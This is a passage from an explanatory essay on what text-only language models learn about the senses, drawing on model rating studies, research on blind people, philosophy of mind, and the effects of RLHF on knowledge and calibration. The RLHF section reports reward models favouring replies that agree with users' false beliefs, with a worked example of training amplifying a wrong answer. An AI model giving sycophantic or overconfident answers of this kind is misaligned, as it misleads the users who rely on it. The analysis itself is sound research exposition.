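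Ratings are the fairer test of how much text can teach, because a model can't accurately rate a word's connection with touch unless it has learned something about that connection. The lists are a better guide to what a model will mention unprompted. A model might correctly rate grief as central to "funeral" and still describe funerals mostly as ceremonies and customs. People may recall a funeral they attended and how they felt there, even if no one asks about feelings.

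### Which gaps have closed

*The Grounding Gap* also compares smaller and larger models from the same families. The table shows their correlations with people. The sensory column averages five features, including colour, touch and sound, while the movement column uses only self-motion.

| Models, smaller to larger | Rating the senses | Rating movement | Listing properties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3, 4 to 27 billion parameters | −0.09 to 0.70 | 0.49 to 0.61 | 0.27 to 0.20 |
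| Llama 3.1, 8 to 70 billion | −0.16 to 0.73 | 0.53 to 0.50 | 0.28 to 0.38 |
| Qwen3, 4 to 8 billion | 0.32 to 0.81 | 0.54 to 0.38 | 0.31 to 0.37 |

Larger models do much better on sensory ratings. The strongest models from early 2026 score between 0.84 and 0.89, about as well as one panel of people predicts another. The large sensory gap that Xu and colleagues found in 2023 has probably closed for ratings, although the studies used different norms and are not directly comparable. Larger models are not consistently better at listing, and the best score in the first experiment came from Llama 3.1 70B, not from any of the newest models.

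Movement remains a weakness, but the evidence is harder to interpret. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored only 0.12 for self-motion, while the much smaller Gemma 3 12B scored 0.69. Gemini's lower score probably doesn't reflect poorer knowledge of which things move. The statement about self-motion was vague, and Gemini may have interpreted it differently from the human raters. A test with several questions about movement, like the Lancaster norms, would be more informative about current models.

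Models that rate words badly may still contain some of the missing information. Chlapanis and colleagues examined two Gemma 3 models with sparse autoencoders, which break a model's activity into separate features that are easier to interpret. For most of the 14 statements, the best-matching feature had a correlation of 0.6 to 0.8 with people's ratings. Gemma 3 4B's own sensory ratings did not match people's at all, but one of its features, which responded mainly to food, had a correlation of 0.58 with people's ratings.

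The researchers then held features at a high value while the model listed properties. A sensory feature raised the share of sensory and motor answers by 5 percentage points, and a social feature raised the share of social answers by 15. So the features affect what the model writes, but they are not very specific. For example, a feature for food will match taste ratings fairly well even if it carries no information about how foods differ in taste.

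### Whether adding pictures helps

Xu and colleagues used their ratings to test whether learning from images had brought GPT-4 closer to people than GPT-3.5. They calculated how strongly people's ratings of each feature correlated with their ratings of sight. The correlation was 0.69 for how easy a word is to imagine, but only 0.01 for taste. GPT-4 improved most on the features most strongly correlated with sight, as expected if images had helped. The strength of this correlation explained 70% of the variation in GPT-4's improvement over GPT-3.5, and 26% of the variation in Gemini's improvement over PaLM 2.

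This is weak evidence about images, because GPT-4 also differed from GPT-3.5 in its training text, its post-training and probably its size. The Llama 3.1 models in the table take no images, yet the larger one was far better than the smaller one at rating the senses. Xu and colleagues also mention that the text-only DeepSeek-V3 performed about as well as GPT-4, so GPT-4's results could have come from better training on text.

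In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about what people see, hear, touch, taste and smell, such as which of four fruits has the roughest skin. In four cases, they made a cleaner comparison by testing both a language model and a vision–language model built from it. The versions with vision scored 2.3 percentage points higher on average.

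In the rating task of *The Grounding Gap*, the text-only Qwen3 did better than its vision–language version, Qwen3-VL, at both sizes, although the two may also differ in other parts of their training. At 8 billion parameters, the scores were 0.70 and 0.52. Adding pictures in the usual way seems to do little for answers to written questions, perhaps because the language model has already learned from text most of what captioned pictures could teach it. Pictures may still matter for other tasks, since none of these tests showed the models an image.

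On average, models did better on Yang and colleagues' questions about taste, touch, smell and sound than on those about sight, but this may reflect the kind of question more than the sense involved. Claude 3.5 Sonnet got 92% of the non-visual questions right, against 88% for people, but only 60% of the visual ones, against 85%. One question about taste asks which of coffee, bitter gourd, corn and green tea is least likely to be bitter, which many people have written about. A visual question asks which way the opening of a 7 faces after a turn of 45 degrees. Answering it requires working through a rotation, which would be just as hard if the 7 were felt with the fingers.

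The models in this study date from 2024 or earlier, so their low visual scores are a poor guide to what current models can do. When the researchers trained GPT-4o mini on some of the written questions and answers, without new pictures, its score on the others rose from 58% to 79%. It still got only 67% of the spatial questions right, compared with 91% for people.

### Human-like concepts from text alone

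Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Revealing emergent human-like conceptual representations from language prediction*, reached a more favourable conclusion about text. They worked with base models, mainly Llama 3 70B, so neither images nor human feedback could explain the results. They gave the model descriptions such as "Earth's natural satellite" and had it produce the matching word. Given 24 examples, it named the right object 89% of the time. The researchers recorded its internal activity just before it produced the word and treated this as its representation of the object.

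These representations predicted how people would rate objects on various scales, such as animals by speed, with a median correlation of 0.82 across 52 combinations of category and scale. The correlation was above 0.5 for all but four combinations. The representations also partly predicted people's brain activity when they looked at pictures of the objects, even in areas that process vision.

A harder test used judgements that people had made from photographs. People saw three objects and picked the one that fitted least well with the other two. The model's representations predicted 52% of these choices. Guessing would predict 33%, and people's choices are too inconsistent for any model to predict more than about 68%, so the model got a little over halfway from guessing to the limit. It did worst where people relied on colour or texture.

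The two 2025 papers have compatible results, although their titles suggest opposite conclusions. Reporting bias could explain why a model trained on text does better on an animal's speed than on the exact shade and texture of a familiar object. Xu, Zhang and colleagues also read the model's internal activity instead of asking it for ratings, which may have revealed information that the model would not have used in an answer. They did not test how strongly people connect words with movements of their own bodies, which is where the other study found the weakest match between models and people.

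### Smell

Smell is a hard test of what can be learned from text because people rarely describe smells precisely, and nobody can reliably predict a molecule's smell from its structure. For example, the two mirror-image forms of carvone contain the same atoms, but one smells of spearmint and the other of caraway. In *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models*, Makri, Minsky and colleagues (2026) wrote 1,010 questions about smell and gave them to 21 model configurations without web access. The best, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 64%.

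Scores on individual tasks varied widely around that average. Claude Opus 4.6 was right 92% of the time about whether a substance has a smell, where guessing would get 50%. Given the molecules that a food or drink gives off and four options to choose from, it identified the source 80% of the time. But when it had to rate how similar two mixtures smell, also with four options, it got only 26%, and no model got more than 35%. Models tended to call mixtures similar if they had molecules in common. This worked for about 85% of the similar pairs that shared many molecules, but almost none of those that shared few. People often find that two mixtures smell alike even when they have no molecules in common.

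Makri and colleagues also asked the models every question twice, once with the names of the compounds and once with a code that describes their structure. Every model did better with names, by about 7 points on average. The researchers conclude that models rely mostly on what people have written about named substances. The difference was small for the strongest models, perhaps because they can work out the name from the code or reason about structure to some extent.

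Giving models more time to reason raised their scores by no more than about 2 points, which suggests that they lack facts rather than the ability to draw conclusions from them. The facts exist outside ordinary writing. Specialised networks trained on molecules and people's descriptions of how each one smells can describe the smell of new molecules about as well as a person can. A model that cannot smell can therefore learn a lot about smell if people have smelled enough substances and recorded the results systematically.

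### Whether the answers were in the training data

Most of the human judgements in these studies were public before the models were trained, so a model could have copied them instead of inferring them from ordinary writing. Conde, Grandury and colleagues (2025), in *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox*, warn that this makes evaluating a model "extremely difficult (if not impossible)" when its training data is secret. They recommend using models with public training data when they are good enough, though such models do not yet perform as well.

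There is direct evidence that models have memorised psychological questionnaires, a related kind of material. *Quantifying Data Contamination in Psychometric Evaluations of LLMs* (2025) tested 21 models on four well-known questionnaires and found that they could recall the questions and the scoring rules. A short questionnaire is probably much easier to memorise than ratings of 40,000 words. But the Glasgow and Lancaster norms are becoming a standard test for models, as in *Psycholinguistic Word Features* (2025), and each reuse could put more copies online.

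Copying published ratings would raise a model's scores, so it casts more doubt on high scores than on low ones. It also doesn't explain some results, such as Gemini 3.1 Pro's scores in *The Grounding Gap* of 0.88 on the senses and 0.12 on self-motion. Both sets of ratings come from the same norms, so a model that had memorised them should have done well on both.

Seeing some ratings may also make a model better at producing others. In *How Does Fine-Tuning Improve Sensorimotor Representations in Large Language Models?*, Wu, Conde and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-4o mini on people's ratings of 2,358 English words and tested it on 1,572 others. Its correlation with people rose from 0.19 to 0.72 on the measure that compares whole profiles. Training only on Dutch ratings of the senses improved its ratings of movement for English words, from 0.11 to 0.35.

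Ratings of some words don't directly show a model what people associate with other words, so the training probably taught GPT-4o mini to turn information it already had into ratings. If so, its low scores before the training underestimated what it had learned from text. However, the improvement depended on the form of the training, because practice on questions and answers about the senses hardly improved its ratings.

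*Large Language Models as Distributional Baselines for Language Tasks* recommends testing models on new material. For norms, this would mean collecting ratings of words that nobody has rated before. A model could not have memorised those ratings, but it might still have learned from published norms how people rate words in general. The paper also recommends searching the training data where it is open, which could detect both problems.

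## What people who lack a sense learn from language

When a model's training data may include published ratings, it is hard to tell how much the model inferred from ordinary language. People who have lacked a sense since birth provide a different kind of evidence. Colour has no counterpart in sound or touch, so a person born blind must learn about it mainly from what other people say and write.

The philosopher John Locke thought that no explanation could make a blind person understand colour. He suggested that such a person, told that marigolds are yellow, might repeat the fact but think "yellow" meant how marigolds feel to the touch.

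### "Look" and "see"

The psychologists Barbara Landau and Lila Gleitman studied how young blind children learn language and published their results as a book in 1985. Blind children start to say "look" and "see" at about two and a half, often as early as sighted children do. When an adult told them to "look up", they reached up and felt the space above them, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Learning Language Outside the Box*. Sighted children turned their heads upward, even when wearing blindfolds.

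The blind children distinguished looking from touching. *A blind child's meaning for look* describes a repeat of the experiment with a totally blind boy of three. When told to look at an object, he explored it by hand, but his responses showed that he gave "look" a different meaning from "touch", "listen" and "taste". Landau and Gleitman's subjects also understood that a person can look without seeing. One of them, four-year-old Kelli, knew that only eyes can perceive colour and that physical objects have colours but ideas do not. She could also say that milk is white and that her dog was golden.

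Locke therefore underestimated what a blind child can learn. But the children connected "look" to a sense they did have, which a text-only model can't do because it has no senses.

### What blind adults know about animals

In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) tested 20 adults born blind and two groups of sighted adults, 20 in the laboratory and 35 online. Participants read the names of animals in Braille or print. They ranked 13 animals by size and 15 by height, and sorted 30 into piles by shape, skin texture and colour. They also picked the animal whose shape differed most from the other two in sets of three, and decided whether various animals have skin, scales, feathers or fur.

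For each pair of animals, the researchers counted how many people in each group had put the two in the same pile, then correlated the blind group's counts with the sighted group's. They also scored how easily sighted people could describe their piles, giving higher scores when people used few words and the same words as each other.

| Sorting by | Ease of description | Correlation between blind and sighted groups | Average correlation of one blind person with the sighted group |
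|---|---|---|---|
| Shape | 0.11 | 0.81 | 0.46 |
| Skin texture | 0.17 | 0.77 | 0.44 |
| Colour | 0.47 | 0.35 | 0.12 |

Blind people agreed with sighted people least about colour, even though colour is the easiest part of appearance to describe. Sighted people grouped polar bears, sheep and swans together as white animals, but the blind group formed no consistent colour piles. This suggests that blind people don't learn about appearance mainly by remembering descriptions.

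Blind and sighted people's average rankings of animals by size were nearly identical, but blind individuals made fewer distinctions between particular animals. For example, both groups ranked elephants and rhinos above bears and cows, but only sighted people consistently ranked bears above cows.

Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer how an animal looks from what kind of animal it is and where it lives. Their errors suggest this kind of reasoning. Half of the blind participants said that hippos have fur, as most land mammals do. Asked whether a parrot, an ostrich or a giraffe had the most different shape, 65% of sighted people picked the parrot, while 63% of blind people picked the giraffe, the only one that isn't a bird. Inference sometimes worked better than looking. Most blind participants correctly said that sharks have scales, but the scales are so fine that most sighted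 participants chose skin. Inference doesn't work well for colour, because animals of very different kinds can have the same colour.

In 2021 Kim, Bedny and two colleagues published a study of what blind people understand about colour, using objects such as lemons, cars and stop signs. Blind participants were less likely than sighted ones to know the colour of a particular thing. *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (Hauptman, Keil and colleagues, 2025) reports that only half of the blind participants in one of the group's studies called bananas yellow. But according to the National Eye Institute's *Blind people can't see color but understand it the same way* (2021), they understood as well as sighted people that two bananas are likely to be the same colour, and why. Both groups also thought that two stop signs were more likely to match than two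 cars. A stop sign's colour helps it do its job, whereas a car works equally well in any colour. Some blind participants therefore understood an object's colour without knowing what it was, unlike Locke's blind person, who knows the fact about marigolds but doesn't understand it.

### Word statistics or inference

Lewis, Zettersten and Lupyan, in *Distributional semantics as a source of visual knowledge* (2019), argued that the animal study had dismissed language too quickly. They measured the distances between Word2Vec-style word vectors for the same animals. These distances correlated with how people had sorted the animals by shape, texture and colour, though the vectors contained much less information about colour than about shape. The vectors also reflected which animals are related. Blind people might therefore have used word statistics to learn even the categories that Kim and colleagues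 think they reason from.

In *Reply to Lewis et al*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) answered that they had never doubted the importance of language and that the dispute was about how people learn from it. Blind and sighted people agreed with each other more than with the vectors, and the vectors led to mistakes that no person made, such as giving feathers to goldfish. Kim and colleagues think people draw inferences from what they hear about kinds. Someone who learns that "florbs" are birds can conclude that florbs have wings, even if nobody has mentioned the two together.

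A third group questioned the assumption that people often mention what is easy to describe. In *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, Ostarek, van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019) searched 750 million words of film and television subtitles. When speakers mentioned an animal's colour, they named the typical one only 25% of the time. For 23 of the 30 animals, the most common colour was an untypical one, as in "white elephant". The same reporting bias affects language models. If blind people learned from such descriptions, they would know little about animal colours, which is what the 2019 study found. Its results for colour therefore do not count against learning from descriptions. Ostarek and colleagues add that people must also learn about kinds somehow, probably through language, so they doubt that either process comes first.

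Statistical learning can also draw on less direct patterns than remembered phrases. In *Implicit communication of word meaning through co-occurrence*, van Paridon and Lupyan used blind and sighted people's ratings of nine colours on scales such as cold to hot. Word vectors trained on fiction predicted both groups' ratings. Removing every sentence that contained both a colour word and a word from a scale, as in "red hot coals", made no meaningful difference. Removing sentences with words that people thought of as linking the two, such as "ice" for blue and cold, weakened the predictions considerably. This second method removed 31% of the text, but the loss of text alone can't explain the result, because another method that removed 80% weakened the predictions less.

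The vectors had therefore connected "blue" with "cold" mainly through other words. This is a little like inference, because it combines separate pieces of information, and it narrows the gap between the two sides. But it only produces an association, which does not explain why stop signs should match in color and cars need not.

### What each side predicts for a model that only reads

If learning from language depends mainly on word statistics, a text-only model should be most accurate about things its training text often connects, directly or through other words. Its mistakes should also follow the statistics. Some smaller language models do call bananas green, presumably because of reporting bias. If inference is essential, a model that only tracks associations should do badly with unfamiliar objects, while a model that can infer should be able to work out some of their features from what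 they are for.

Large models complicate this comparison because they can memorise so much. Hauptman and colleagues note that GPT-4 gives brown as the colour of aardvarks and pink as the colour of axolotls. Nobody could infer these colours from the kind of animal, so GPT-4 must have learned them in some other way. The fact that it succeeds where blind people struggle is therefore not evidence that it reasons as they do.

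Hauptman and colleagues looked for signs of reasoning by asking 19 blind adults, 59 sighted adults and GPT-4 how many colours various objects have. The 60 objects formed pairs with similar shapes. In each pair, having many colours would help only one of the objects do its job. For example, a fairy-tale book needs to appeal to children, while an instruction manual does not.

Blind people's estimates correlated on average at 0.59 with those of a sighted group, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. GPT-4's estimates correlated on average at 0.5 with those of both blind and sighted individuals. Both the people and GPT-4 gave more colours to objects that had a reason to be colourful. For the differences within pairs, GPT-4's answers correlated at 0.6 with blind people's, but their correlation of 0.23 with sighted people's was not statistically significant.

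This suggests that language provides much of the relevant information, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 used it. The model could have reasoned about why manufacturers choose colours or drawn on descriptions of fairy-tale books. Text also may not have been its only source. Hauptman and colleagues describe the version they used as text-only, but Xu, Peng and colleagues, in their study of word ratings, classed GPT-4 as a model that had also learned from images. A better test would describe the purpose of a newly invented object to a model trained only on text, then ask about the object's colours.

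### Expertise through talk

The sociologist Harry Collins studied the same problem in experts. Physics World's *Spot the physicist* reports that he spent so long among physicists who were trying to detect gravitational waves that he could essentially pass as one of them in conversation. He calls this interactional expertise, which means being fluent in the language of a practice without being able to do the practical work.

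Collins (2004) argues in *Interactional expertise as a third kind of knowledge* that a community's language depends on the kind of bodies its members have. If no one could see, for example, people would hardly have developed words for colours. But Collins thinks an individual can learn the community's language without having that kind of body.

He and his colleagues tested this with an imitation game, an early form of the Turing test. A judge puts open-ended questions to someone who has an ability and someone who is pretending to have it, and tries to tell which is which. In one version, colour-blind people pretended to see colours normally. The judges could not distinguish them from people who did, according to the team's account in Mind Hacks' *What do you need to do to be considered an expert?* (2008). The team attributed this to colour-blind people having spent their whole lives among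 people who talk about colour.

In another version of the experiment, people without perfect pitch pretended to have it, and the judges could pick them out. Perfect pitch is the ability to identify a musical note without hearing another note for comparison. It is rare, so most people have heard little conversation among those who have it. The colour-blind people who pretended to have normal colour vision, by contrast, had grown up hearing others talk about colour. *Experiments with interactional expertise* explains that people can pass as members of a group only if they know its language well.

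A text-only model has read an enormous amount of text by people with every human sense, so Collins's results suggest that it could pass as having those senses too. But colour-blind people have more than talk to learn from. *Colour-emotion associations in individuals with red-green colour blindness* explains that people with the most common form confuse certain colours, such as red and brown, but still see others. They can also look at the object under discussion and notice when someone disagrees with them. In pre-training, a model reads records of such conversations but doesn't take part in them.

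### How blind people differ from a text-only model

Blind people can touch things, hear them, move around them and ask questions about them. Yang and colleagues cite blind people's other senses as a reason to be cautious about comparing them with language models, and Harnad rejects the comparison for the same reason. A blind person who has never touched an elephant has still felt rough skin and stood next to something large.

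Locke thought that a blind person could learn a statue's shape from a description, but not its colour, because they already know shapes by touch. Kim and colleagues cannot fully rule out a similar explanation for the results of their animal study. Blind people agreed with sighted people most about shape and texture, which they have felt in other objects, and least about colour, which they have never experienced. A text-only model has no experience of any property, just as blind people have none of colour. Even with colour, though, blind people can draw on their other senses, since a blind person who learns that red goes with heat has felt heat.

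The effect of handling objects also shows up in gestures. In *Gestural and Verbal Evidence of Conceptual Representation Differences*, blind and sighted people used silent gestures to express the meanings of words. Blind people gestured about as often as sighted people for objects they could handle, such as a banana, but less often for animals and objects they could not handle.

A model has the advantage of reading much more than a person does. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (Xie and Alanwar, 2026) estimates that people take in between 30 million and 400 million words by the age of 20. A large language model trains on at least a thousand times as much, so it can pick up rare facts that a blind person may never hear.

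Studies of blind people show that language can teach a great deal about a missing sense to someone who has other senses, but they cannot show how much it could teach a learner with no senses.

### Mary, and thinking without senses

In 1982, the philosopher Frank Jackson imagined a more extreme case, a scientist named Mary who knows every physical fact about colour but has spent her life in a black-and-white room. When she leaves and first sees something red, she seems to learn what seeing red is like. Jackson used the story to argue that some facts are not physical.

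Chalmers uses the case of Mary to ask what experience adds to a thinker's abilities. Inside her black-and-white room, Mary can use the word "red" knowledgeably, but Chalmers thinks she only partly grasps the concept until she sees red. If she reasons perfectly, though, it isn't clear that seeing red lets her answer any question she couldn't answer before. It may at most let her answer faster. If so, question-based tests, including the imitation game and ratings of sensory words, could miss the difference between knowing about an experience and having it.

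Chalmers also asks whether a being with no senses could think at all. In the eleventh century, the philosopher Avicenna imagined a man created floating in space, with his eyes covered and his limbs not touching. Avicenna thought this man would still know that he existed. But the man would still have senses, even though he wasn't using them, so Chalmers imagines a "pure thinker" that has never had any senses or even mental images. It might start with simple sums and eventually prove that there are infinitely many prime numbers.

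Chalmers argues that a pure thinker, a being that can think but not sense, is conceivable, and that we should therefore accept it as possible unless we find a reason not to. He considers several possible reasons, including the theory that concepts are partly made of sensory experience. That theory is plausible for "red" but much less so for "two", and he thinks the other theories also apply only to some thoughts. A pure thinker could also have concepts such as cause, object and truth, and could speculate about the world outside it.

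If it could also read and write, it could learn about particular things. Reading about Barack Obama would let it think about him, through the kind of causal history that Mandelkern and Linzen describe. But it would still only partly grasp concepts such as "red" and "dancing", and perhaps spatial concepts too.

Chalmers admits that his arguments are not conclusive, since researchers might discover a hidden connection between thinking and sensing. Harnad could also reply that a pure thinker is easy to imagine only because our own number words already mean something to us. Still, given Chalmers's argument, those who say all thought requires senses need to show more than that some concepts depend on them.

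If Chalmers is right, a text-only model's lack of senses does not by itself prevent it from thinking or understanding. That would not show that any model thinks or understands. Chalmers leaves aside other objections, such as the claims that thinking requires biology or that models have no communicative intentions.

Evidence about people who lack a sense doesn't show whether a model is conscious. Chalmers imagines pure thinkers as conscious beings that experience thinking but have no sensations, though he notes that they would also be possible if something without conscious experience could think. A good description of an experience also doesn't show that the speaker has had it. Blind people who have never seen a colour can explain why objects have the colours they do. When Hauptman and colleagues asked GPT-4 about the colours of instruction manuals, it referred to "most I've seen", but that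 phrase is common in human writing, so it isn't evidence that GPT-4 had seen any.

Adding images to a model would not settle the question. Pictures and text both reach it as sequences of binary numbers, and it may process them in similar ways. Chalmers asks why one sequence should give a model sensory experience if the other does not. He leaves this open but leans towards thinking that a text-only model could be doing something like sensing when it processes an image file written out as text.

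## What human feedback changes in a model

Someone who can see will eventually correct a blind person who says that bananas are red. Pre-training never corrects a model's own statements in this way. RLHF does to a limited extent, because people judge the model's own answers. Their judgements could give the model knowledge that it did not get from reading, or they could mostly change which parts of its existing knowledge appear in its answers.

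### How much a ranking can say

The amount of feedback gives a first indication. Ouyang and colleagues collected rankings of four to nine answers for about 33,000 prompts. Nine answers can go in 9! = 362,880 different orders, leaving aside ties, so a ranking of nine conveys at most

log₂(362,880) = 18.5 bits

One bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question when both answers were equally likely. Nine answers form 36 pairs, but the ranking doesn't convey 36 bits, because anyone who knows that A beat B and B beat C already knows that A beat C. A ranking of four conveys at most 4.6 bits. Even if every prompt had come with nine answers, the total would have been

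33,000 × 18.5 bits = about 610,000 bits, or 76 kilobytes

As plain text, that is roughly 13,000 words. By LeCun's count, a large current model trains on at least 60 terabytes of text, nearly 800 million times as much.

The real figure must be lower, because the raters were inconsistent. If each contractor departed at random from a shared standard 16% of the time, any two would agree on about 73% of pairs, which is the rate observed, and a single comparison would convey only about 0.36 bits about the standard. The contractors' roughly 13,000 example answers contain far more information than the rankings, but the model learned from those answers by prediction.

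A small amount of information can still have a large effect if it selects among things that already exist. A ten-digit telephone number holds about 33 bits, enough to reach one person among billions, though it contains nothing of what that person knows. Similarly, a base model that reads "How do I get lemon juice out of a silk shirt?" might continue with advice, more questions from the same forum or a joke about dry cleaners, because it has learned to write all of these. A few thousand rankings that place advice above jokes can change how it responds to almost every request. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) similarly explains that reinforcement learning on a language model doesn't have to discover good behaviour from scratch, because it starts from a base model with strong prior knowledge and stays close to it.

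Human raters can only rank answers that the model writes. If it answers a question correctly once in a hundred attempts, the correct answer will appear in only about 9% of batches of nine. Feedback can therefore teach a model which of two plausible dates is right much more easily than it can teach a date that the model never produces.

### When the raters are wrong

Suppose a base model is asked many times whether limes float. In 60% of its answers it says, correctly, that they usually sink, and in the other 40% it repeats the popular mistake that they float. The raters have never put a lime in water, and 70% of them prefer the false answer. How often will the model give the false answer after training?

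The formula for fitting a reward model turns a difference in scores into a probability of preference, so it also works in reverse. A 70% preference implies that the false answer scores higher by log(0.7 ÷ 0.3), or 0.85. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, use a standard result for what happens next. If training maximises reward minus the penalty for drift exactly, the new probability of each answer is

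p_new(y | x) = p_start(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) ÷ Z

where β is the weight of the penalty and Z is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to 1. Set the true answer's score at 0 and β at 0.5. The false answer's weight is then 0.4 × e^(0.85/0.5) = 2.18, and the true answer's is 0.6 × 1 = 0.6. The model gives the false answer 2.18 ÷ 2.78 = 78% of the time, more often than the raters chose it.

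Now suppose the raters put a lime in a bowl of water first, and 90% choose the true answer. Its score is higher by log(0.9 ÷ 0.1), or 2.20, which multiplies its starting weight by 81. The model gives the true answer about 99% of the time. The weight of the penalty determines how far training exaggerates the raters' preferences:

| Penalty weight β | False answer, when 70% of raters prefer it | True answer, when 90% of raters prefer it |
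|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 82% |
| 1 | 61% | 93% |
| 0.5 | 78% | 99% |
| 0.25 | 95% | Over 99.9% |

The base model had the same information about limes in every case. Its starting probabilities also remain in the formula, so a later round of careful ratings could undo the damage. Coelho Mollo and Millière's argument that feedback selects a model's states for tracking the facts therefore depends on raters like the ones with the bowl of water. The calculation assumes only two possible answers and training that reaches the exact optimum, which real training only approximates.

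The size of the shift depends on how often the model gave the true answer before the feedback. If it had done so 99% of the time, the same mistaken raters would have raised the frequency of the false answer only from 1% to about 5%.

Shapira and colleagues tested how often reward models give higher scores to replies that agree with a user's false belief. They used factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they had a model write 64 replies that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake, then scored them all with publicly available reward models. Agreement scored higher on average on 30% to 40% of the questions. They then had a model write several replies and kept the one with the highest score. Where agreement had scored higher, choosing from more replies made the model agree with the user's mistake more often. It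 made the model correct the user more often on the remaining questions, where correction had scored higher.

### Preferences and exam scores

Ouyang and colleagues called their trained models InstructGPT. Contractors preferred the largest one's answers to those of GPT-3, the base model, 85% of the time. When the researchers gave GPT-3 a prompt designed to make it follow instructions, contractors still preferred InstructGPT's answers 71% of the time. The prompt therefore closed part of the gap without changing the model. Contractors even preferred the answers of an InstructGPT model with 1.3 billion parameters to those of GPT-3, which has 175 billion. The smaller model can hardly have contained more information about the world, so its advantage must have come from how it used the information it had.

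InstructGPT also gave answers that were both truthful and informative about twice as often as GPT-3 on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions. In tasks such as summarising, where the prompt contained all the information needed, it made things up in 21% of its answers, compared with 41% for GPT-3. Contractors who had supplied none of the training data preferred InstructGPT about as often as those who had, so the model had not just learned the tastes of particular raters.

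*A Technical Survey of Reinforcement Learning Techniques for Large Language Models* (Srivastava and Aggarwal, 2025) describes RLHF as still the dominant method for aligning models with what people want. Exam scores from before and after RLHF make it easier to judge whether it also adds knowledge. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) gives average scores on the multiple-choice parts of a range of exams of 73.7% for the base version of GPT-4 and 74.0% for the version after RLHF. OpenAI concluded that the model's ability in exams came mainly from pre-training.

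More recent models gain somewhat more. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) compared the base and post-trained versions of six open models on MMLU, a set of multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects. Post-training raised accuracy by 3.7 percentage points on average. In each of the three model families, the larger model gained less, and Qwen3 30B gained only 0.7 points. Post-training now includes much besides human ratings, so even these gains may not come from them.

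TruthfulQA gave a different result for GPT-4. The base model scored only slightly higher than the earlier GPT-3.5, but its score rose a great deal after RLHF. For example, GPT-4 rejected the claim that you can't teach an old dog new tricks. A good predictor of text tends to repeat popular misconceptions like this one, but raters who recognise them can make the less popular true answer more likely, as in the calculation about limes. OpenAI did not check whether the feedback data included questions from the test, so some of the improvement might have come from training on them.

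### Confidence

A model is well calibrated if, for example, about 70% of the answers it gives a 70% probability are right. OpenAI reported that GPT-4's base version was highly calibrated on part of MMLU, and that post-training significantly hurt its calibration. *Just Ask for Calibration* (2023) reports the same pattern in Llama-2-70B.

Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues confirmed it in all six of their newer models. They grouped answers by the model's confidence and averaged the gap between confidence and accuracy across the groups. By this measure, a model that was always 90% confident and right 70% of the time would have an error of 0.20.

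| Model | Base | After post-training | After post-training, in chat format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.07 | 0.12 | 0.17 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.06 | 0.08 | 0.11 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.14 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.06 | 0.38 | 0.42 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.10 | 0.22 | 0.25 |

The pre-training loss explains why base models' confidence matches their accuracy so well. Suppose a model answers 70% of a set of two-choice questions correctly. If it gives its chosen answer a probability of 0.9 each time, its average loss is 0.76. If it gives 0.7, the loss falls to 0.61. Nakkiran, Bradley and colleagues (2025), in *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts*, argue that pre-training makes such easy improvements. Nothing comparable in preference training keeps a model's confidence in line with its accuracy. In the limes example, preference training changed the probability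 of the true answer from 60% to either 22% or 99%, depending on the raters.

Nakkiran and colleagues also showed that base models' calibration extends to the meaning of what they write. They sampled 50 answers to each question and grouped those that meant the same thing, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris". If 35 of the 50 answers were Paris, the model's confidence in Paris was 70%. Nearly all the base models they tested were well calibrated by this measure, as long as they answered without reasoning first. Many of the post-trained models were overconfident.

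It is less clear which part of post-training harms calibration. Nakkiran and colleagues compared three versions of one Mistral model. The base version and the one trained only on example answers were better calibrated than the one that had also been through direct preference optimization. But *On the Calibration of Large Language Models and Alignment* (2023) attributed the harm to training on example answers and found that RLHF added little more. The two studies used different models and data. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues compared only the first and last stages, so their results can't settle the disagreement. Preference ratings may therefore cause less of the loss in calibration than the GPT-4 result suggested.

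Post-training doesn't seem to remove all of a model's information about its own uncertainty. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues showed tuned models an answer and asked how likely it was to be right. The models' average confidence was 16 to 27 percentage points higher, depending on how they were asked, when the answer was presented as their own than when the same answer was presented as the user's. Presenting a model's answers as the user's made its confidence more accurate without retraining. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (2026) adds that most benchmarks give "I don't know" the same zero as a wrong answer, so developers who train for high scores reward guessing.

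### Variety

Feedback can also narrow a model's answers even when no rater is wrong. Suppose 60% of people first think of "sour" when they hear "lemon" and 40% think of "yellow", and a base model answers in the same proportions. If each rater prefers the answer they would have given, the formula with a penalty weight of 0.5 raises "sour" to 77%, so the model fits the majority's preference better but represents the population less accurately.

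In *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea* (2025), Murthy, Ullman and Hu used models to simulate groups of people. They compared how much the simulated people and real people varied in the colours they associate with words and in how similar they find various concepts. No model matched the variation among real people, and models given preference training generally varied less than versions trained only to follow instructions.

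*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) tracked the change through each training stage of OLMo-2, whose developers released each intermediate version. It had each version make random choices with given probabilities and measured the distance between those probabilities and the frequencies of the model's answers. For a fair coin, a model that said "heads" 90% of the time would have a distance of 0.4. The distance was 0.236 for the base model, 0.321 after training on example answers, 0.411 after preference optimization and 0.442 after reinforcement learning with outcome rewards. Preference optimization accounts for less than half of the increase, and the base model was already an unreliable sampler. The models could still describe the distributions correctly, so they had not lost the information about the right frequencies.

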